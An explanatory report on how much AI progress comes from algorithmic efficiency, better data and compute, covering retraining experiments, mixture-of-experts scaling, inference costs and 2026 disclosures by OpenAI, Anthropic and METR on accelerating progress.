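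Reasoning models complicate these estimates further because they partly replace training compute with inference compute. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and took an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold gain a year. But it also generated about seven times as many tokens, and by his estimate it cost $38 to run through the index, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore came from spending more on inference. Scher doesn't think this matters much for catastrophe risk, since running a model costs little compared with the budgets of many malicious actors. Shah replied that today's models can't yet do the most dangerous tasks, and that the cost of inference does matter on the hardest tasks they can do.

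### The cost of running a model

Inference efficiency has its own trend, which researchers usually measure through prices. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, which Scher lists, the price per token falls 9-fold, 40-fold or 900-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. An answer may still not get cheaper if newer models use more tokens.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, using the cheapest provider they could find for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value at their release, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of about 12 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

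They then separated the causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of open-weight models should therefore mostly reflect technology, and any faster fall in the market as a whole suggests shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware costs leaves the contribution of algorithms. The factors multiply:

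| Cause of the yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The threefold contribution from algorithms looks consistent across the two tests, but the 90 per cent interval for science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also depends on using only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the algorithmic contribution on science questions disappeared. On a software engineering test, they had so few models that the data were consistent with no fall in cost.

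"Algorithms" here includes distillation and better training data. It can also include the effects of extra training compute, because training a smaller network for longer can make a model cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute roughly tenfold. Some of the fall in running costs therefore came from using more training compute, and doesn't show that developers needed fewer operations overall.

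Costs fell fastest for the most capable models, dropping 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. But running the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. A new capability may therefore be expensive at first and become affordable within a year or two, while access to the newest capabilities may increasingly be limited to people with large budgets.

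### If compute had stood still

None of these estimates shows how fast efficiency would have improved without more compute. Compute grew throughout the period, so its effect is hard to separate statistically from that of date. Ho and colleagues got an efficiency gain of 20-fold a year from a simple regression on date and compute. They got 2.7-fold from much the same data when they first estimated the effect of compute from all their models together and then looked at what remained.

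A better statistical method would solve only part of the problem, because larger clusters also allow more experiments and so may themselves cause efficiency gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes this to its limit by assuming that experimental compute $E$ is the only input to better methods. The multiplier $A$ that turns training compute into effective compute then follows

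$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ reflects how much harder ideas become to find and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. Dividing by $A$ shows that its growth rate is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. For that rate to stay constant, $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$ has to equal $\lambda$ times the growth rate of $E$. Efficiency therefore grows in proportion to compute.

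If the growth of experimental and training compute both slowed from 4.5-fold a year to 2.1-fold, half the exponential rate, the yearly efficiency gain would eventually fall from 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which slow down after about 2028, the paper forecasts that models will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. Allowing for researchers as well as experiments makes little difference. By the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

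The paper assumes this link between compute and efficiency and does not test it. The same historical data would also fit the possibility that researchers would keep finding better methods at the old rate on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency would then improve 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold in three years, and a limit on hardware would do little to stop capabilities from spreading. If the paper's assumption is right, such a limit would slow efficiency gains too. Experiments that retrain old and new designs at fixed amounts of compute can at least show how much of the measured gain depends on scale.

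## Experiments that separate algorithms, data and scale

Statistical studies of past models can't easily show whether a better method helps someone with little compute as much as someone with a lot. Ho and colleagues, for example, assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, because they had too little data to test whether it improves faster at $10^{25}$ FLOP than at $10^{21}$. Experiments that retrain old and new designs suggest that the biggest advances in model design help large training runs far more than small ones, and that small runs have gained more from better data than from better design.

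### Retraining old designs

A team at MIT ran the most detailed of these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to explain the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

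Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the formula that transforms signals between layers) gave a 1.17-fold one. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's signals at a stable size.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but together the changes gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution. Estimates that multiply separately measured gains are therefore likely to be too high.

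The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and extrapolated the results to larger runs.

| Scale of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
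|---|---|---|
| About $10^{15}$ FLOP | 7.9 | Experiment |
| About $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | 29 | Experiment |
| Typical notable model of 2017 | 77 | Extrapolation |
| Typical notable model of 2023 | 352 | Extrapolation |

The figure for 2023 assumes that developers divided their compute between model size and training data according to a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Under that rule, developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 the team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The MIT team calculated that switching to the Chinchilla rule made little difference at the scales Kaplan had studied, but gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. This calculation assumes that developers had followed the older rule, and for many models nobody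 outside the company knows whether they had.

Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because he and his colleagues derived it from small models, and the MIT results may have the same weakness. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about $10^{23}$. The MIT team also notes that researchers have tuned LSTMs far less than Transformers at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap.

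Older evidence supports the estimate for 2017. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used the translation results published with the original Transformer. The best earlier system for English to German had taken $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, and a basic Transformer did slightly better with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, a gain of at least 23-fold. For English to French, a larger Transformer gave a gain of about 50-fold. These figures are somewhat lower than 77-fold but don't depend on extrapolating from tiny models. No similar check exists for 2023, because nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale.

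### Flat and rising curves

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and compute-equivalent gain on the vertical axis, a scale-independent improvement is a flat line, because its gain is the same at every level of compute. A scale-dependent improvement is usually a rising line. In the following made-up example, the scale-independent improvement always gives a fourfold gain, while the gain from the scale-dependent one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

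| Size of training run (FLOP) | Gain from the flat improvement | Gain from the rising improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 4 | 0.25 |
| $10^{20}$ | 4 | 1 |
| $10^{22}$ | 4 | 4 |
| $10^{24}$ | 4 | 16 |
| $10^{27}$ | 4 | 128 |

The rising line is about as steep as the one the MIT figures imply for the Transformer once developers adopted the Chinchilla rule. The rising line starts below 1, so someone who tested the method at $10^{18}$ FLOP would find that it quadrupled the compute needed, and might abandon it.

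Sanderson and colleagues looked for this pattern by training scaled-down versions of GPT-2 in two sizes, the larger with about 165 million parameters. Three methods they classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. With the compute-dependent methods, the smaller model did worse than the baseline and the larger one roughly matched it. This is consistent with a benefit that grows with compute, although these methods gave no benefit at either size.

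The MIT team notes that FlashAttention, one of the three compute-independent methods, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. It should therefore contribute little to a gain measured in FLOP.

Henry Josephson, a co-author of the study, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that compute-dependent methods may account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative historical gain. That estimate comes mainly from a literature review. Almost all the compute-dependent methods the researchers found were the Transformer or its derivatives, so the evidence that the biggest advances depend on scale comes largely from one invention.

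### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without a proportional increase in operations. The MIT team assumed, based on earlier literature, that this design gives a constant twofold gain. In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought argues that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute, citing two sets of experiments.

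*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reports over 100 experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. It estimates that mixture-of-experts models give a 20-fold compute saving over ordinary (dense) models at $10^{20}$ FLOP, rising to more than 40-fold above $10^{25}$. Some earlier studies found that the advantage shrank as models grew. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this partly to experiments that trained every model on the same amount of data, which left the larger ones undertrained. When they increased the data along with model size, the advantage grew.

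For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They too found that the advantage grows with compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP for one design. To check the formula, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters when both were trained on the same trillion tokens.

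The gain grows with scale in these studies, but estimates of its size differ. Krajewski and colleagues estimate far more than a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Even in their results, the gain only doubles when compute increases 100,000-fold. The gain from mixture-of-experts models therefore seems to depend on scale much less than the gain from the Transformer did.

### How much progress needed bigger training runs

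A scale-dependent method becomes more valuable as training runs grow, even if nobody improves it. In the first version of their paper, the MIT team projected that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient relative to the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, given the amount of compute developers actually used. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 91 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's notes put the gain at only 155-fold for someone whose training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

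For a total gain of $G$ over these 96 months, the doubling time is

$$T = 96 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln G}$$

| Training compute | Gain over eight years | Average gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as it did historically | 21,400 | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 155 | 1.9 | 13 months |

Forethought adds that almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Someone who already had a Transformer in 2017 and never bought more compute would have seen much slower progress, at least from the methods the MIT team counted.

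The team has since lowered its projected gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 11 months. The two scale-dependent changes still account for 88 per cent of the gain. The new figure is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain that the team set out to explain, so other improvements may have contributed a lot.

Ho finds the argument about scale plausible but incomplete. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as he estimates, it should have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs don't differ much. A few scale-dependent methods could explain part of that. But AI also became more capable in the year before he wrote, though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data more likely explains that.

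### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains most of the gains. Developers have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered or model-generated text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to matter more, citing reinforcement learning and new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

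An experiment published in September 2026 compared data and model design directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose an openly published recipe for building and training a model, and a public data set. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The data sets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and data set, using between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

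At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain, while six years of better models gave 3.7-fold. Data contributed about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two gains predicts a 44-fold gain, but using the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the MIT experiments, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separately measured gains.

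The MIT team attributes much less to data. It cites estimates that most common web data sets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and leaves data out of its main total because these estimates are so uncertain. The difference may come partly from what each group measured. The MIT team ran no experiments on data and measured loss on text similar to the training data, whereas filtering may help most on the kinds of questions in benchmarks. The choice of benchmark also matters. In the 2026 experiment, models trained on a data set called the Pile did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

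The researchers who ran the 2026 experiment warn that data may matter less in large models than in small ones. A small model has little capacity, so useless text does more harm. A large one may be able to learn from almost anything, and strict filtering could leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought's notes cite a paper that found filtering helps at low compute but eventually becomes harmful as compute increases. If the gain from filtering does fall with compute, data would explain less of the progress at the frontier than the 12.0-fold figure suggests.

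Small experiments may also understate the value of better model designs. Many design changes keep training from breaking down when a run uses more parameters, longer texts or more chips, so they have little effect on a run that would have worked anyway. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between carefully tuned designs can almost disappear when models have 1.3 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens. Such a run takes nearly $10^{21}$ FLOP, about 80 times the largest budget in the experiment on data and models. The paper also finds that better data makes comparisons between designs more informative, because the models learn more skills within the same budget.

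### Why the source of progress can be ambiguous

If a method's value depends on scale, there may be no single answer to whether efficiency or compute caused some progress. Suppose a developer adopts the rising improvement from the table and also expands its training runs from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, so that its effective compute increases 128,000-fold relative to the old method.

| Order of changes | Credited to efficiency | Credited to compute | Efficiency's share (logarithmic) |
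|---|---|---|---|
| Method first, then compute | 16 | 8,000 | 24% |
| Compute first, then method | 128 | 1,000 | 41% |

The total is the same in both orders, but a factor of 8 counts toward efficiency in one order and toward compute in the other, because it requires both the method and the larger run. With the flat improvement, efficiency would contribute a factor of 4 and compute a factor of 1,000 in either order.

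The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. The MIT team imagines developers training mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year, without changing the design. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a dense Transformer, because the team assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is constant. Measured efficiency can therefore grow quickly even when developers only add compute to an existing design.

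For estimating risk, it is more useful to ask who could reproduce the progress. If part of what looks like an unexpected efficiency gain appears only at $10^{27}$ FLOP, only developers with clusters large enough for such training runs can obtain that part. A forecaster who worries about wider access should treat it like an unexpected increase in compute.

### Which developers benefit

With the rising improvement, a leader training at $10^{27}$ FLOP gets a 128-fold gain, a smaller developer at $10^{24}$ gets a 16-fold gain, and someone with only $10^{20}$ gets none. The ratio of the leader's effective compute to the smaller developer's grows from 1,000 to 8,000. The smaller developer still gains more than it would from the flat improvement, so a scale-dependent method can spread dangerous capabilities while increasing the leader's advantage.

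A developer between these extremes can benefit, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips and performed similarly or worse. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most, including mixture of experts, work best at scale. DeepSeek had much less compute than Meta, but enough to benefit from those methods.

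Scale-dependence also weakens the prediction by Gundlach and colleagues that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up. Their model assumes that better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor. If the leader gets a larger factor, its advantage lasts longer, although diminishing returns to compute could still close the gap eventually. Cheaper chips also help small developers, who get more out of published methods when they can afford larger runs.

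Better public data sets have the opposite effect if they help small models most. The argument about wider access would apply much better to an efficiency surprise from filtering text than to one from a new architecture. The first illustrative forecaster, who put the risk of catastrophe at 14 per cent after an efficiency surprise and 11 per cent after a compute surprise, would have reason to raise the estimate above 14 for an improvement in public data and to move it closer to 11 for a method that works only in the largest runs. The same distinction affects how well a compute cap would work and how far AI systems could improve their own software on fixed hardware.

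Large developers may also be better at finding scale-dependent methods. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most independent researchers have. Such experiments could reveal a promising method without a full training run.

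### Post-training and unpublished methods

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but none of these experiments measures how its gains change with scale. The MIT team cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought suspects that this gain also depends on scale. Reinforcement learning achieves little if a model almost never earns a reward, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has published a curve of the compute-equivalent gain at different scales. Researchers would also have to decide how to measure whether a model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar tasks, which is probably where reinforcement learning matters most.

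The experiments also cover only methods and data that developers have made public. Frontier developers may have private techniques that scale quite differently, and they can test them at scales that academic researchers can't afford. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

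## What developers disclosed in 2026 about faster progress

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their internal measurements, which suggest that progress had sped up. Both companies plotted pretraining loss against time rather than against training compute, so analysts have had to infer the cause from the timing of the speed-up and from discrepancies between measures of progress.

### OpenAI's loss figures

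On 22 November OpenAI published a graph of the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. The company measured each model before post-training, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

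overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Cotra and Denain left the internal model out and fitted two straight lines to the rest of the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, so perplexity went from falling 2 per cent a year to falling 14 per cent. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up from seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

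During the slow period, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but, as Mowshowitz points out, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a loss that GPT-4.5 had already reached.

How remarkable the new pace is depends on how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss by a given amount. The next table uses two invented conversion rates.

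| Fall in loss per tenfold increase in effective compute | Implied yearly growth in effective compute before the break | Implied yearly growth after the break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 0.10 | 1.7-fold | 36-fold |

At the higher rate, the recent pace would be close to the 45-fold yearly growth implied by Epoch AI's estimates for compute and efficiency, and the years before 2026 would be the exception. But at the lower rate, the recent pace would be far faster than construction and research produce in any normal year.

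Even the right conversion rate would not show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from efficiency. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If newer models lay on the same curve as older ones, the improvement would have come from compute. If they lay below it, they would have reached a lower loss than the old methods could with the same compute.

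### Delayed research and larger training runs

gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the break and that METR was wrong to leave this explanation out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

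gw infers that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the methods its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then used spare hardware for a few progressively larger training runs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud, which would leave enough time, especially if some of the runs overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

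The long flat stretch in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is what one would expect if gw is right. Loss fell by an average of nearly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026. Steady underlying progress at that rate would produce a flat line followed by a steep one if OpenAI couldn't use its improvements for two years and then used them all at once. Loss should fall more slowly once that backlog runs out. This prediction may be hard to test, because Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, which could keep loss falling quickly after the backlog is gone.

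gw's explanation doesn't say how much of the fall came from efficiency, since the old research results are an efficiency gain and the larger runs are extra compute. It does change how surprised a forecaster should be. If researchers found a method in 2024 and OpenAI first used it in 2026, the method is evidence about the pace of research in 2024, and the jump in 2026 says little about how fast people are finding new methods now.

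Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat. That fits gw's view that OpenAI had an unusual stall, but such a stall can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did.

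### Could the break be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. OpenAI tested its models only on code and has trained its recent models with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall quickly without an equal improvement elsewhere.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tests whether the choice of text matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main findings hardly depended on which one he used. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than those 19 models'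 developers did.

Mowshowitz also points out that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, its loss per token is 0.90 when the old tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 when the new one splits it into 900 longer tokens, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If the losses weren't corrected, such a change would have hidden some of the improvement after GPT-4 and made the early trend look too flat. It wouldn't explain the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

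OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz still doubts that the break is an artefact. Anthropic's curve somewhat supports his view, since Anthropic used different data.

### Capability that loss doesn't measure

If base models suddenly began improving much faster, the finished models' test scores should show a similar sudden acceleration. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in two broad measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's own index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the method behind METR's index.

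In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by working through a problem in many steps. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The researchers think the balance between better prediction and better use of tokens has shifted over time at OpenAI. If so, gains from better use of tokens must have slowed in 2026 as loss began to fall faster, or the capability trend would have steepened. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

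Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149, although their pretraining loss was roughly the same, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than three and a half years of progress at the slower rate. Kaplan similarly reports that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable while leaving loss almost unchanged.

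To estimate how common this is, Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, after adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (52 per cent, 95 per cent interval 35 to 75) happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of the leading companies' models.

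The developers haven't published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, so a 22-point gain at constant loss could reflect a much better training method, a large increase in post-training compute, or both. The gain didn't require larger pretraining runs or better pretraining data.

### Longer answers

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so some of the recent progress might have come from greater use of inference compute. Epoch AI compared several trend lines for each of four capability measures, judging them by how well they predicted later models. For the three measures on which progress sped up, the best option was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI couldn't isolate the cause, because greater use of inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering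 all arrived within a few months of each other.

Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't speed up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Models may also gain less from extra inference when they can't use it to run tools and try again. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

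A comment on Redwood Research's essay *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking the title's claim by comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast METR's time horizon doubles. Suppose the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, doubles every four months. If the inference cost of such tasks also doubles every four months, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If the inference cost doubles every two months, then after a year the tasks are 8 times as long but 64 times as expensive, so the cost per hour has risen eightfold, an increase developers couldn't sustain for long.

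Longer answers are a poor explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss curve. As overfeed.news notes, OpenAI says that reasoning in steps doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to internal data could in principle determine how much of a speed-up came from compute. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

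METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

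According to a quotation in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is the most useful finding for separating efficiency from compute. Training compute may well have kept growing quickly and accounted for a good deal of the progress, but if it grew at its old rate, it can't explain why progress sped up. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who considers compute efficiency a very large component of the acceleration in AI research.

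dprkay is unsure whether METR's statement rules out a single jump in compute. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models above its Opus family. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump with the arrival of Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. On that reading, a larger model could account for part of what METR measured, and the lasting acceleration would be smaller.

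METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share was less than half. He uses a formula in which

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

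where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the compute available for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, and labour then accounts for only 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Some of that labour may come from hiring. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, according to dprkay, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

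Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says instead that only the growth of labour accelerated, while compute kept growing at its old rate. More compute for experiments could explain an acceleration only if its own growth had sped up, so he and Tadepalli disagree about the growth rate of compute, a figure that Anthropic has and outsiders don't. Davidson also thinks that some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning, which let the same research effort improve AI more.

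If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up came from both efficiency and compute. Anthropic would have trained better models without increasing training compute any faster, but it would have found the methods for doing so by running more experiments. For the access effect, these methods count as efficiency gains because a rival who learned them could use them without repeating the experiments, though one who had to discover them alone would need a large cluster.

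### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the withheld evidence. One researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration is redacted in the published text, which shows only that it was a factor other than AI.

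A developer's summary can also differ from what its data suggest. In August, Anthropic published a report estimating that AI sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

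### One speed-up at each company

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether the acceleration at Anthropic has anything to do with AI doing research, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores showed no sign of that change, but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025.

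OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI-driven research had caused a second acceleration after the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they originally were. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Few people credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the assistants of the time weren't good enough.

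This explanation is simpler than METR's, but it fits the timing poorly. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so reinforcement learning would need to have become large enough to change the trend only some months later. The explanation also doesn't cover pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning barely affects. METR's access to internal data makes its account more credible, although the public can't see the evidence that persuaded it. Future scores should help to decide between the two explanations, because a one-time change in method would lead to a new steady rate of progress, whereas growing help from AI would make the rate keep rising.

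### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Loss stays on the old curve when plotted against FLOP | OpenAI has published no such plot; METR rules out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic |
| Better pretraining methods or data | Loss falls below the old curve at equal FLOP | No published comparison at equal FLOP |
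| Delayed gains used together | A flat stretch, a steep fall, then a slower trend | OpenAI's loss was flat for almost three years, then fell steeply |
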